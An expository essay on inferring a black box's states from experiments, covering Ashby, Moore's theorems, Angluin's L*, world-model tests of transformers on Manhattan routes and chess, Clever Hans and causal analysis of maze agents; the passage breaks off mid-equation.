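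The entries in each cell agree, so the transitions are single-valued, meaning that the present switch position and lamp colour determine the next colour. Ashby calls such a system determinate. Six rules replace the whole protocol, and they give a prediction for any sequence of switch positions.

The evidence for the six rules is uneven. Two cells contain only one entry, so they can't show whether the box responds consistently under those conditions. Collecting even one entry per cell can take a long time, because a box with m input states and n output states has m × n cells. The engineer's device described at the start, with 100 joint lever settings and a needle that rests at 0 or 7, would need at least 200 transitions.

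Now suppose that at second 13 the lamp turns red. The cell for a blue lamp with the switch down then contains "blue, blue, red", so the transitions are no longer single-valued. Ashby offers two ways to proceed.

The experimenter can take more variables into account. A chemist may get inconsistent results from a reaction until someone allows for traces of chloride. In the lamp example, the switch had been up just before seconds 3 and 11, but down just before second 12. If the experimenter adds the previous switch position as a variable, the cell splits into two, each with consistent entries. But with enough extra variables, every cell holds a single entry and any record looks determinate, so a new variable is justified only if it predicts transitions that the experimenter has not yet seen.

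Alternatively, the experimenter can stop trying to predict single steps and look for statistical regularity. If a blue lamp with the switch down turns red about a third of the time in each of two successive long stretches of the record, that frequency is a stable property of the box.

Ashby concluded from the procedure that, in general, once the inputs and outputs are fixed, everything an experimenter can learn from the box comes from re-coding the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". The six-cell table is a re-coding, and so is an average, a graph or an equation. If nobody recorded the room's temperature, no later analysis can reveal whether the lamp depends on it. An analyst who claims more than the protocol supports must be relying on something else, such as experience with similar boxes. That may be reasonable, but it is separate evidence and needs its own defence. Forecasting also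 requires the assumption that the box will keep behaving as before.

### Memory as a hidden variable

The lamp box's next colour seems to depend on where its switch was a second ago. Suppose a small component inside charges up while the switch is down. Someone who could see the charge could predict the next colour from the present colour, switch position and charge, without knowing where the switch had been.

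Ashby argued that when part of a determinate system is hidden and the rest becomes unpredictable, an observer may be able to restore predictability by taking earlier events into account, and that this is what it means to say the system has a memory. He described a calculator that produces a 1 or a 2 depending on how a magnetic tape is magnetised. The tape's state depends on whether the operator closed a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape can predict the result from the machine's present state, while one who cannot needs to know about the switch and will say that the machine has a memory. The two observers are describing different systems, only one of which includes the tape.

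Whether an explanation of a system's behaviour has to refer to the past depends on the observer. Ashby also claimed that memory is not an objective thing that a system either has or lacks. This goes a little too far, since the magnetised patch on the tape exists whether or not anyone can see it.

The weights of a chatbot's underlying language model normally stay the same throughout a conversation. The chatbot's software typically sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one, and the model computes its probabilities from all of that text. A tester who records only the latest message and the reply will see "And the other one?" get different answers in different conversations, and will have to conclude that the chatbot has a memory. Recording the full text sent to the model makes this unnecessary, because the same text gives the same probabilities. The conversation history is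 therefore part of the chatbot's state and part of the model's input.

Describing the history as input lets the tester record and control it, but doesn't reduce the amount of testing, since every possible history becomes a separate input. A hidden history, such as a chatbot's private notes about a user from earlier conversations, is harder to deal with. Moore's proofs concern how far experiments can recover such hidden states.

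### Different machines with the same record

The lamp box's protocol does not show whether the box remembers its previous switch position or its previous lamp colour. Both explain the odd result at second 13 equally well, since the lamp had been green just before seconds 3 and 11 but blue just before second 12. If the other five rules hold, the lamp can become blue only from green with the switch up, and can stay blue only with the switch down. So whenever the lamp is blue, the switch was down a second earlier if and only if the lamp was also blue then. A box that remembers its switch and a box that remembers its lamp will always behave identically if they start on red, so further trials would not help.

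Ashby cites a more general result by the American mathematician Claude Shannon, who showed that indefinitely many networks of electrical relays can produce any given behaviour. The connections an experimenter finds also depend on the inputs and outputs chosen. Someone who tests a radio electrically will draw a different diagram of its connections from someone who pushes and pulls its parts, because an insulator joins two parts mechanically but separates them electrically.

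Ashby calls two machines isomorphic if a one-to-one relabelling of one machine's states turns its table into the other's. A box with a knob that turns left or right and a bell with three notes could be isomorphic to the lamp box. The heavy wheel and the electrical circuit from the first section are isomorphic, and the equation az″ + bz′ + cz = w describes both, where w is the input, z is the output, z′ and z″ are the output's rate of change and acceleration, and a, b and c are constants. An engineer whose wheel is too massive to test can build the circuit instead and read the answer from its meter. The match may hold only over a certain range, for example if the spring on the wheel could snap.

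Most models are simpler than what they represent. Ashby calls a suitable simplification a homomorphism, which merges several states into one while keeping the transitions single-valued. In his example from arithmetic, whether the product of two numbers is odd or even depends only on whether each number is odd or even. These rules are complete in themselves, although they cover only a tiny part of multiplication.

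Other mergers destroy the regularity. An experimenter who cannot tell red from green would find that, with the switch up, "red or green" is sometimes followed by "red or green" again and sometimes by blue. The box would look erratic only because the experimenter had missed a difference that affects which colour comes next.

Two sound simplifications can also support statements that seem to conflict. Ashby describes a machine with five states that always ends up alternating between two of them. If an observer merges all the states in which it can alternate, the simplified machine enters one state and stays there. The statements "it never settles" and "it settles" are both true because they describe different systems.

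AI testers who mark each run of an agent as a pass or a fail reduce a vast number of possible runs to two outcomes. An agent often passes some runs of a task and fails others, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks, and then only a frequency describes its performance. Whether the simplification is good depends on the question. Ashby advised asking for what one really wants to know. An astronomer studying a cluster of 20,000 stars, for example, may want to know whether it will contract into a ball or spread into a disc, but does not want the path of every star. A buyer may need only the pass or fail result, while a researcher trying to find out why an agent fails has to keep a record of the steps it took.

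### Drawing the boundary of an AI system

Regulators and researchers have no settled definitions of an AI model or an AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained weights and its architecture, the plan for how the weights are connected. It defines a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs. The difference can determine who is responsible for what happens. The paper describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of their system had elicited the behaviour.

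A tester can draw the boundary in several places, and each choice gives a different box with a different protocol.

| The box | Inputs to record | Outputs to record |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The full text it receives | A probability for each possible next word |
| The model with software that picks the words | The full text and the settings for picking words | A piece of text |
| A chatbot | The user's messages | The replies |
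| An agent | The task and whatever its tools return | The actions it takes |

Sampling settings, which control how a model picks words, can change its behaviour a great deal while its weights stay the same. Suppose a model gives "Monday" a probability of 60%, "Tuesday" 30% and "Friday" 10%. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.5, "Monday" has a 78% chance and "Friday" 2%. At T = 2, "Monday" has a 47% chance and "Friday" 19%. If a protocol leaves out the temperature, testers could mix results from systems that are, for their purposes, different.

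Some of the apparent randomness in a chatbot's replies comes from a hidden variable called the seed. The software usually picks words with a random-number generator, and the seed is the starting number that determines the generator's whole sequence. A tester who controls the seed, the settings and the computation can often get the same reply to the same text every time. Someone using a commercial chatbot usually can't control these, and has to estimate how often each reply occurs instead.

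When testing an agent, the tester must also decide whether to treat its tools as part of the box. Suppose an agent with a web browser is asked for the price of a train ticket and gives different answers on Monday and Tuesday. If the browser is part of the box, the tester cannot see why the answer changed. If the browser is outside, the page it returned is an input, and the record may show that the price changed. A hospital that wants to know what its staff will experience should test the whole product, including the tools. A tester who wants to attribute the behaviour to the model needs to record what the tools returned and hold the hidden instructions and other software constant.

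### Resetting, copying and updating

Ashby calls a state of a box inaccessible if no manipulation of the inputs can restore it. For example, an enemy mine may explode while someone is investigating it. Animals that learn present a milder form of the same problem, since a rat that has run a maze can't be returned to its state before it had seen one. Psychologists get round this by using a new rat, which works because they usually want to know about the species rather than one animal.

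A tester who has a copy of a model's weights can restore an earlier state of the model by reloading the conversation up to that point. For example, the tester can reload the first ten messages, then send the same eleventh message to 100 copies and count how often each reply occurs, or send two versions that differ by one word and compare the replies. No animal experiment allows this, because no two rats have identical brains and histories.

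Testing a hundred copies of one model is like testing one individual a hundred times, so their agreement is no evidence about other models. Ashby's psychologist did not have this problem, because a hundred rats are a sample of a species.

Resetting a system restores only what the tester controls. An email that an agent has sent cannot be unsent, and if the agent deletes a shared file, the next run starts under different conditions. Testers therefore often run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that they can return to its starting condition. A tester who reaches a chatbot only through an ordinary user account can open a new conversation, but may not be able to clear what the provider has stored about the account.

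If the provider changes the weights or hidden instructions during testing without announcing it, the later results come from a different system. The tester may mistake the change for randomness, and pooling results from before and after it would give a frequency that describes neither version.

A tester can guard against changes to the system by recording the date and any version label with every entry, and by repeating a fixed set of control questions in each session. Suppose a control question gets "yes" in 90 of 100 fresh conversations in February and in 60 of 100 in March. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 comparisons, so if the test software has not changed, the tester should start a new protocol. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence, since an update might affect only subjects that the control questions do not cover. If the weights can be downloaded,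 the tester can avoid the problem by keeping a copy.

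## Working out a system's states from experiments

When part of a system's state is hidden, a table like Ashby's is not enough, and the experimenter has to infer the hidden states from longer runs of inputs and outputs. Edward Moore worked out the limits of this inference in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His were thought experiments on machines that existed only on paper, so he could prove what an experimenter with unlimited patience and perfect instruments could find out.

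A sequential machine in Moore's sense has a finite number of states. At each step it receives one input and moves to a state that depends only on its current state and that input. Its output depends only on its current state.

### One copy or two

Moore's machine A has four states, two inputs and two outputs.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
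| q1 | 0 | q4 | q3 |
| q2 | 0 | q1 | q3 |
| q3 | 0 | q4 | q4 |
| q4 | 1 | q2 | q2 |

Suppose an experimenter has this table and a copy of the machine, and wants to know which state the copy is in. The task looks easy because every pair of states is distinguishable, meaning that some sequence of inputs produces different outputs from the two states. Only q4 outputs 1. Input 0 separates q2 from q1 and q3, and input 1 separates q3 from q1 and q2.

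The experimenter must choose one of these inputs first. If the machine shows 0 and the experimenter gives it a 0, q1 and q3 both lead to q4, and from then on the machine behaves the same way whichever of the two it started in. If the experimenter begins with a 1 instead, q1 and q2 both lead to q3. Every experiment has to begin with a 0 or a 1, so no experiment on a single copy, however long, is certain to identify the starting state.

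With two copies in the same state, the experimenter can give 0 to one and 1 to the other. The results are different for each starting state.

| Starting state | Output at the start | Output of the copy given 0 | Output of the copy given 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| q4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moore compared the single-copy result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because the input used to answer one question destroys the evidence needed to answer another. A psychologist with only one rat has the same problem. Someone testing a chatbot can avoid it if they are able to reload the conversation and try a different input.

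An experimenter can find out a machine's present state more easily than its starting state. After one input of 0, an experimenter who has seen the outputs 0 and then 1 knows that machine A is in q4. Outputs of 0 and then 0 mean that it is in q1, and 1 and then 0 mean that it is in q2. Moore proved that for any machine with n states, all distinguishable from one another, some experiment of at most n(n − 1)/2 steps reveals the machine's present state. An experimenter who also has the machine's table can then predict its behaviour.

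### Why no finite experiment identifies an unknown machine

An experimenter with a real black box does not have the table. Moore's second theorem is that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have produced the same record, though a further experiment could distinguish the two.

The proof constructs the other machine. If the experiment on machine A lasted 1,000 steps, the new machine consists of 1,001 copies of A's table, stacked like floors, plus a state with an output different from A's. Each input moves the new machine to the state that A's table gives, but one floor higher. Every floor has the same outputs as A, so the two machines behave identically for 1,000 steps. The next input moves the new machine from the top floor to the state with the different output. The new machine has only about 4,000 states.

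For any finite experiment on a machine, there could be a second machine that gives the same results but counts its steps and changes its behaviour only after the longest run has ended. Testing more copies does not help, because each copy of the second machine would have its own counter. A longer experiment does not help either, because a machine with a longer count would match those results too. An engineer may wonder whether a counter inside a device has run out, and Moore's theorem shows that no amount of testing can exclude one set to run out later.

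The experimenter may well think such a machine unlikely, because people don't normally build 1,001 identical floors followed by a fault. The record contains no evidence for this judgement, which is about how people make machines.

### Limiting the number of states

Before testing a black box, an experimenter assumes that it belongs to some set of systems, called the candidate class. Moore's second theorem applies when this class contains every finite machine. Moore then asked what an experimenter could learn if the class were smaller.

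His main positive results concern strongly connected machines, in which inputs can lead from any state to any other. This assumption excludes cases like Ashby's exploding mine.

Moore's fourth theorem is that, among all the machines that behave the same way as a given strongly connected machine, exactly one has the fewest states, ignoring the states' names. To find it, the experimenter merges any states that no experiment could tell apart.

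The lamp box in the last section is an example. The design that stores its previous switch position has five reachable states, and the design that stores its previous colour has six. In both, all the states with a red lamp behave the same way from then on, so they merge into one. Each design then reduces to the same four states: red, green, blue after green, and blue after blue.

A property is identifiable if the possible observations, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. The lamp box's four-state table is identifiable if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states. The experimenter would have to open the box to find out whether the component inside stores a switch position or a colour, because the box's behaviour doesn't determine this.

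Moore's sixth theorem limits how long a test has to be. If a machine has n states and all are distinguishable, the experimenter can tell any two apart by observing at most n − 1 outputs in a row. The proof first groups the states by their present output, which gives at least two groups. It then splits the groups by the outputs that can follow one step later, then two steps later, and so on. Each step must split at least one group until every state is alone, because if one step splits nothing, no later step can. There are therefore n groups within n − 2 further steps. So for a machine with at most ten states, if two states give the same outputs in every test that is nine outputs long, they will also give the same outputs in any longer test.

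The ninth theorem concerns identifying the whole machine. Let m be the number of possible inputs and p the number of possible outputs. If the experimenter knows that the machine is strongly connected and has n states, all distinguishable, then some experiment on a single copy will identify it within

n^(nm+2) · p^n / n!

steps. Most of this formula is a count of the candidates. The machine's table has nm cells for the next state, and each could contain any of n states, which gives n^(nm) possibilities. There are p^n ways to assign outputs. The names of the states make no difference, so the experimenter can divide by n!, the number of ways to arrange n names. The bound then allows n² steps for each remaining candidate.

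For two states, two inputs and two outputs, there are 32 candidates and the bound is 128 steps. For a machine the size of machine A, there are nearly 44,000 candidates and the bound is about 700,000 steps. For ten states, the bound is about 2.8 × 10^18 steps, which would take roughly 90 billion years at one step a second. Many machines would need far fewer steps than these upper limits, but some do take an enormous number.

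### The combination lock

Moore's example of a difficult machine works like a combination lock. It has n states in a row. The correct input moves it to the next state, and any wrong input sends it back to the first. The output is 0 in every state except the last, where the lock opens and the output is 1.

A combination lock with n states opens after n − 1 correct inputs in succession. With m possible inputs, there are m^(n−1) possible combinations, and each step of an experiment completes at most one new attempt. The correct combination may be the last one tried, so no method can guarantee success in fewer than m^(n−1) steps. For a keypad with ten digits and a four-digit code, guaranteeing success takes at least 10,000 steps.

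If the engineer's device contained a lock with only 11 states, the engineer might have to try all 10^20 sequences of ten lever settings to discover that the lock could open. A limit on the number of states guarantees that an experiment can finish, but the experiment could take longer than a human lifetime.

A four-digit combination lock is hard to open by trial and error because every wrong code gives the same result. If the lock clicked after each correct digit, someone could find the digits one at a time, in at most 40 attempts. Recording more output from each trial can therefore help far more than running more trials. This is one reason for AI testers to record a language model's probabilities for the next word, when these are available, as well as the word it outputs.

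### States as sets of possible continuations

Moore started with a machine and asked which of its states an experimenter could tell apart. In the late 1950s, the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode instead started with inputs and outputs, and defined states entirely in terms of them.

Suppose a box has two buttons, labelled a and b, a lamp and a reset switch. Pressing a does nothing. The lamp is lit whenever the number of b presses since the last reset leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so after 3, 7, 11 and so on. Myhill and Nerode treat two histories of presses as equivalent if every sequence of further presses would leave the lamp in the same state after both. Pressing b once is therefore equivalent to pressing it five times. Pressing it once is not equivalent to pressing it twice, because one more b lights the lamp only in the second case.

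Each group of equivalent histories counts as one state. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite machine can produce the behaviour if and only if the number of groups is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state per group. The box with the lamp has four states. A box whose lamp lit whenever a and b had been pressed equally often would have infinitely many, because each surplus of one button over the other needs a different continuation to make the counts equal. No finite machine could therefore reproduce its behaviour for histories of every length.

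This definition of a state is operational, so an experimenter can apply it without knowing whether the box contains gears, relays or neurons. However, it requires checking every continuation, and there are infinitely many.

### Learning a machine by asking questions

In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, the American computer scientist Dana Angluin (1987) turned the idea into an efficient procedure called L*. The learner asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership question, the learner asks for the result of one sequence of inputs. For the box with the lamp, the learner can answer this by resetting the box, pressing the buttons and looking at the lamp. In an equivalence question, the learner presents a complete guess at the machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a sequence for which the guess and the real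 machine give different results.

The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* work through a slightly later version of L* on a system that behaves the same way as the box above. The learner knows only the two buttons.

The learner first checks the lamp after a reset, after input a and after input b, and finds it off each time. The simplest guess is a machine with one state whose lamp never lights. The teacher rejects this guess and gives the counterexample bbb.

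In the guess, one press of b made no difference. To check this, the learner presses bb after a reset, which leaves the lamp off, and then after b, which turns it on. So b leads to a new state, and the learner will now apply bb as a test to every history. The learner then works out where the buttons lead from the new state. After bb the lamp is off, and it is still off after a further bb, which matches the results for a reset. The second guess is therefore a machine with two states in which b switches between them and the lamp still never lights, so the teacher can give the same counterexample again.

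This time the learner had wrongly treated bb as a return to the start. A further b lights the lamp after bb but not after a reset, so bb leads to a third state, and b becomes another standard test. When the learner applies all the tests after bbb, the results match none of the existing states, so it has found a fourth state without needing another counterexample.

| Buttons pressed since reset | Lamp now | Lamp after a further b | Lamp after a further bb |
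|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | Off | Off |
| b | Off | Off | On |
| bb | Off | On | Off |
| bbb | On | Off | Off |
| bbbb | Off | Off | Off |

The results for bbbb match those for no presses, and pressing a never changes a row. The learner's third guess, which the teacher accepts, is a ring of four states in which each press of b moves the system one step.

Each row of the table is a short sample from a state's set of continuations. L* works without the complete set because it only needs enough tests to separate the states found so far, and each counterexample leads to one more. Angluin's original version, which *Learning Automata* (2024) sets out as a step-by-step program, also looks for histories with identical rows whose successors differ, and adds a test to separate them.

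For a machine with n states and m inputs, the lecture notes show that the learner needs at most n equivalence questions and about n²(1 + m) + n log₂ c membership questions, where c is the length of the longest counterexample. For four states, two inputs and a counterexample of length three, this is about 54 membership questions of a few presses each. Moore's bound for a machine of the same size was 700,000 steps, but his experimenter had only one copy of the machine, no reset switch and nobody to ask for a counterexample.

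The counterexamples matter most. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considered machines that accept exactly one string of n binary digits, like combination locks. If the teacher answers equivalence questions with only "yes" or "no", the learner may need 2^n − 1 questions, which is more than a million for a string of 20 digits. If the teacher also gives counterexamples, the learner can guess that the lock never opens, and the only counterexample the teacher can give is the combination.

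### Replacing the teacher

A real black box has no such teacher. Answering the equivalence question requires already knowing the machine, and Moore's second theorem shows that testing alone cannot justify a "yes". So the learner has to use a substitute.

An experimenter can assume a limit on the number of states and run every test needed to rule out machines within that limit that differ from the current guess. In the worst case, each additional state allowed for multiplies the number of test sequences by the number of inputs. For a box with two buttons, allowing for ten more states than the current guess means checking about 1,000 sequences of presses. For the engineer's device with its 100 settings, allowing for just five more means checking ten billion.

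Working out a system's states from experiments can still be practical for devices with few inputs. Chalupar and colleagues, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, built a Lego robot to press the keys of a smartcard reader for internet banking. Their software inferred a model of the reader with four states, which exposed a security flaw. A newer version of the reader had three states and did not have the flaw.

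The other approach is random testing. Angluin showed that a learner can replace an equivalence question with a batch of randomly drawn inputs and treat the guess as correct if it agrees with the machine on all of them. For the i-th guess, the learner draws

(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

inputs. The final guess will then disagree with the machine on less than a fraction ε of inputs, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The reasoning is that a guess that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs passes q random tests with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^q. The formula makes q large enough to keep this below δ/2 for the first guess, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on, and these can never add up to more than δ. To be 95% sure of an error rate below 1%, the learner needs 369 inputs for the first guess and 508 for the third.

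The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and it concerns how often the guess is wrong. Suppose a lock opens on one sequence of 20 button presses, and the learner tests it with random sequences of that length. The guess that it never opens will almost certainly pass. This guess is excellent by the formula's standard because it is wrong for only one sequence in about a million, even though it is wrong about whether the lock can be opened.

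### Testing a neural network's map of Manhattan

A neural network trained on sequences of moves or directions never sees a table of states either. Researchers have asked whether it still learns a world model of the game or city behind the sequences, and they have commonly tested this by checking how often its next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the Myhill-Nerode theorem to show why this test can be badly misleading.

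Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if the column is full. Suppose a program ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns with equal probability. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, all seven moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, even though the program contains no information about the board.

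The program passes because different positions can allow the same next moves and differ only in what they allow much later. In one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues show, the shortest continuation that is legal on one board and illegal on the other has four moves. About 8.8 × 10^27 continuations of 29 moves are legal on both boards and so don't help to tell them apart.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations in two ways. A compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. A distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are allowed after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the continuations it identifies that really do separate the states, and recall is the share of all separating continuations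 that it identifies. Both tests compare the network with a machine that the tester already knows, so unlike L* they cannot discover the states of an unknown world. They also use the continuations a network allows, whereas Richens and colleagues have since studied how to recover a world model from an agent's choices.

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them, written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on three sets of routes. The first contained the shortest paths, the second contained shortest paths after random changes to the streets' lengths to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks through the city. The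 sets ranged from 2.9 million to 91 million routes.

The networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal. For pairs of places that it had not seen together in training, the network trained on shortest paths gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A probe, a small program trained to read information from a network's internal activity, identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

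To test compression, Vafa and colleagues picked an intersection and a destination, and found two routes to the intersection. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route, and checked whether the network also gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other route. A single failure meant that the network had treated the two situations as different. They also applied the tests to two existing networks that played the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated ones. A perfect score on each test is 1.

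| Network's training data | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi routes, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi routes, shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi routes, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, artificial games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The length of the test matters. The network trained on random walks scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared complete continuations.

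Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by this network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a made-up one only when a route made no sense without it. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors did not look like occasional mistakes by a system with the right map.

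The scores also predicted which networks would cope poorly when some of their moves were replaced. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-path network's turns with other legal turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns. In Othello, the network trained on artificial games coped with any number of replaced moves, but the championship network's share of valid games fell to 66% with 1% of moves replaced and to 5% with 10%.

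Some of the low scores may result from what the networks were trained to predict. A network trained on shortest paths learns which turns a sensible driver would take, so it gives a low probability to a turn that is legal but pointless. The test counts any turn below 1% as one that the network does not allow. Poor recall may therefore show that the network never learned to distinguish illegal turns from bad ones, which is a gap in its training data as much as in its map. Compression scores can suffer in a similar way in Othello. If two openings reach the same board but one looks like the work of weaker players, a network trained to imitate players may do better by predicting different moves after each. Neither point explains why replacing so few turns ruined the routes, so that result is more convincing evidence that the networks lacked a usable map.

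Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on a puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the whole arrangement. It scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of statements and rejected it after another set with the same meaning. Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, 0.53. These scores are harder to interpret than the taxi results, because the test used five further clues for each pair of equivalent sets, and a model failed the pair if its judgments differed on any of them. A model that judged every clue correctly 84% of the time and made its errors at random would also score about 0.21.

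Puzzles and maps have definite rules about what may come next, but most requests to a chatbot do not. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) adapts the idea to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. It tests whether a model gives similar probabilities to possible answers whenever the user's intention is the same. Two differently worded requests for the same thing correspond to two routes to the same intersection.

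### Playing against the network

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object to the 1% threshold because the figure is arbitrary and can affect the result. They test for a simpler property, soundness. A network is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample shows that it is not.

They had a theoretical reason to require only soundness. A network in training sees examples of legal games but, unlike Angluin's learner, cannot ask questions about them. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a learner cannot in general identify even a finite machine's rules exactly from such examples. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, under reasonable assumptions, a learner can still learn to produce only valid sequences, so a network could in principle be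 sound.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on chess games, using six collections of games and four training methods. The networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. The researchers then had each network play 1,000 games as black against a program that always made legal moves. At each turn, the program looked for the move after which the network would give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

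None of the 24 networks was sound, and against most of them the program forced an illegal move in nearly every game. One network, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 67% of games against an opponent that moved at random, and in 97% against the program. Vafa and colleagues chose their most hostile detours by taking the move the network rated least likely, but an opponent that always played this way generally did about as well as one that moved at random. The program succeeded because it had access to the network's probabilities, and a rising probability of an illegal reply showed that the search was getting closer before the network made an illegal move.

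The most robust networks had learned from 16 million games between people. The program beat one of them in just under 40% of games when play began from openings in the training data, and succeeded in 86% when play began after 60 random legal moves. The network had seemed safer mainly because its moves tended to lead to familiar positions. More training data reliably improved the networks, but also training them to track the pieces' positions made almost no difference.

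These networks are small, with 86 million weights each, and they learned only chess, so the results are weak evidence about the large chatbots of 2026. But they provide a real example of the machine in Moore's second theorem. Balogh and Jelasity limited the training games to 150 moves. Many of the networks, especially those trained on large collections to predict all the legal moves at once, played dependably up to about that length and then suddenly began to make illegal moves, so an experimenter who stopped every game at move 150 would have had no sign of the failure.

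## Changing one factor at a time to separate rival explanations

Moore's theorems concern an experimenter who wants a machine's complete table. Most testers have several explanations that fit the behaviour they have seen and only need to know which is right. They can often find out by changing one factor at a time.

### The horse that seemed to calculate

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans appeared to read, do sums, tell the date and recognise musical notes, answering mostly by tapping a hoof. Professor Carl Stumpf had looked for the usual tricks of animal trainers and found none, and Hans's owner, Mr von Osten, plainly believed the horse's abilities were real. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that settled the matter.

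Pfungst decided beforehand what each result would mean. If Hans could answer when nobody present knew the answer, von Osten was right and the investigation would end. If Hans could not, he must depend on a signal from the questioner or the surroundings, which Pfungst would look for by blocking one sense after another.

Pfungst tested the horse's reading by holding up numbered cards that only the horse could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, to rule out fatigue or confusion as the cause of the horse's failures.

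| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 trials | 3 of 31 trials |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 trials | 0 of 12 trials |

Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans, who strained to see round them. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. Pfungst had earlier used smaller blinders supplied by von Osten, but often could not tell whether Hans had seen anything. With these blinders, Hans was right in 24% of the trials in which he definitely saw nobody and in 72% of the doubtful ones. Counting the doubtful trials as "not seen" would have given a success rate of about 53% and led to the conclusion that Hans did not need to see. A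 tester therefore has to check that an intervention changed what it was meant to change.

Von Osten's theory was that Hans could hear questions even when the questioner only spoke them inwardly. When von Osten blocked the supposed sound, for example with ear-muffs, Hans failed in 19 of 20 trials. When he left a way for it to reach Hans, the horse succeeded in all 28. Pfungst repeated the experiment and found that Hans could answer correctly with his ears covered. Von Osten's expectations had changed along with the factor he was testing, and Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

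The signal was a tiny movement. After asking a question, the questioner unknowingly bent forward a little, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by varying the movement. Hans failed when questioners suppressed it, and anyone who made it deliberately could get him to tap any number they chose.

Hans had a remarkable ability to read people. But von Osten's explanation and Pfungst's both predicted that Hans would answer correctly in an ordinary performance, so no number of ordinary performances could have decided between them.

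### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pfungst's trials can illustrate three kinds of question that researchers now distinguish.

- A question about association asks what goes with what in a record. How often is Hans right on occasions when the questioner is out of sight? In symbols, this is P(correct | hidden).
- A question about intervention asks what happens when someone sets a factor. How often is Hans right if the experimenter hides the questioner? This is P(correct | do(hidden)).
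- A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Hans has just tapped 8 correctly. Would he have done so if the questioner had been hidden?

The first two questions can have different answers. Pfungst noticed that Hans did worse towards evening. If questioners had also tended to stand out of sight in the evening, a record of ordinary performances would have mixed the effect of hiding with the effect of the hour. The hour would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and its supposed effect.

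The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The analyst writes an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its causes and chance. The operator do(Y = y) replaces the equation for Y with Y = y and leaves the other equations unchanged. When an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to hide the questioner, the hour no longer influences that choice.

### Following the reward or the floor

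Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues applied these ideas to small AI agents in simulated mazes in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020). In one maze, an agent walks up a corridor to a junction, and a reward pill lies at either the left or the right end. The floor is grass when the pill is on the left and sand when it is on the right.

Déletang and colleagues compared agent A, trained only on mazes where the floor and the pill matched in this way, with agent B, trained on all four combinations. In ordinary runs both reached the pill about 99% of the time, so their success did not show whether they were following the pill or the floor.

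Let C be a coin toss that selects the maze, F the floor, R the position of the reward and T the end that the agent reaches. The equations are:

F = grass if C is heads, sand if C is tails
R = left if C is heads, right if C is tails
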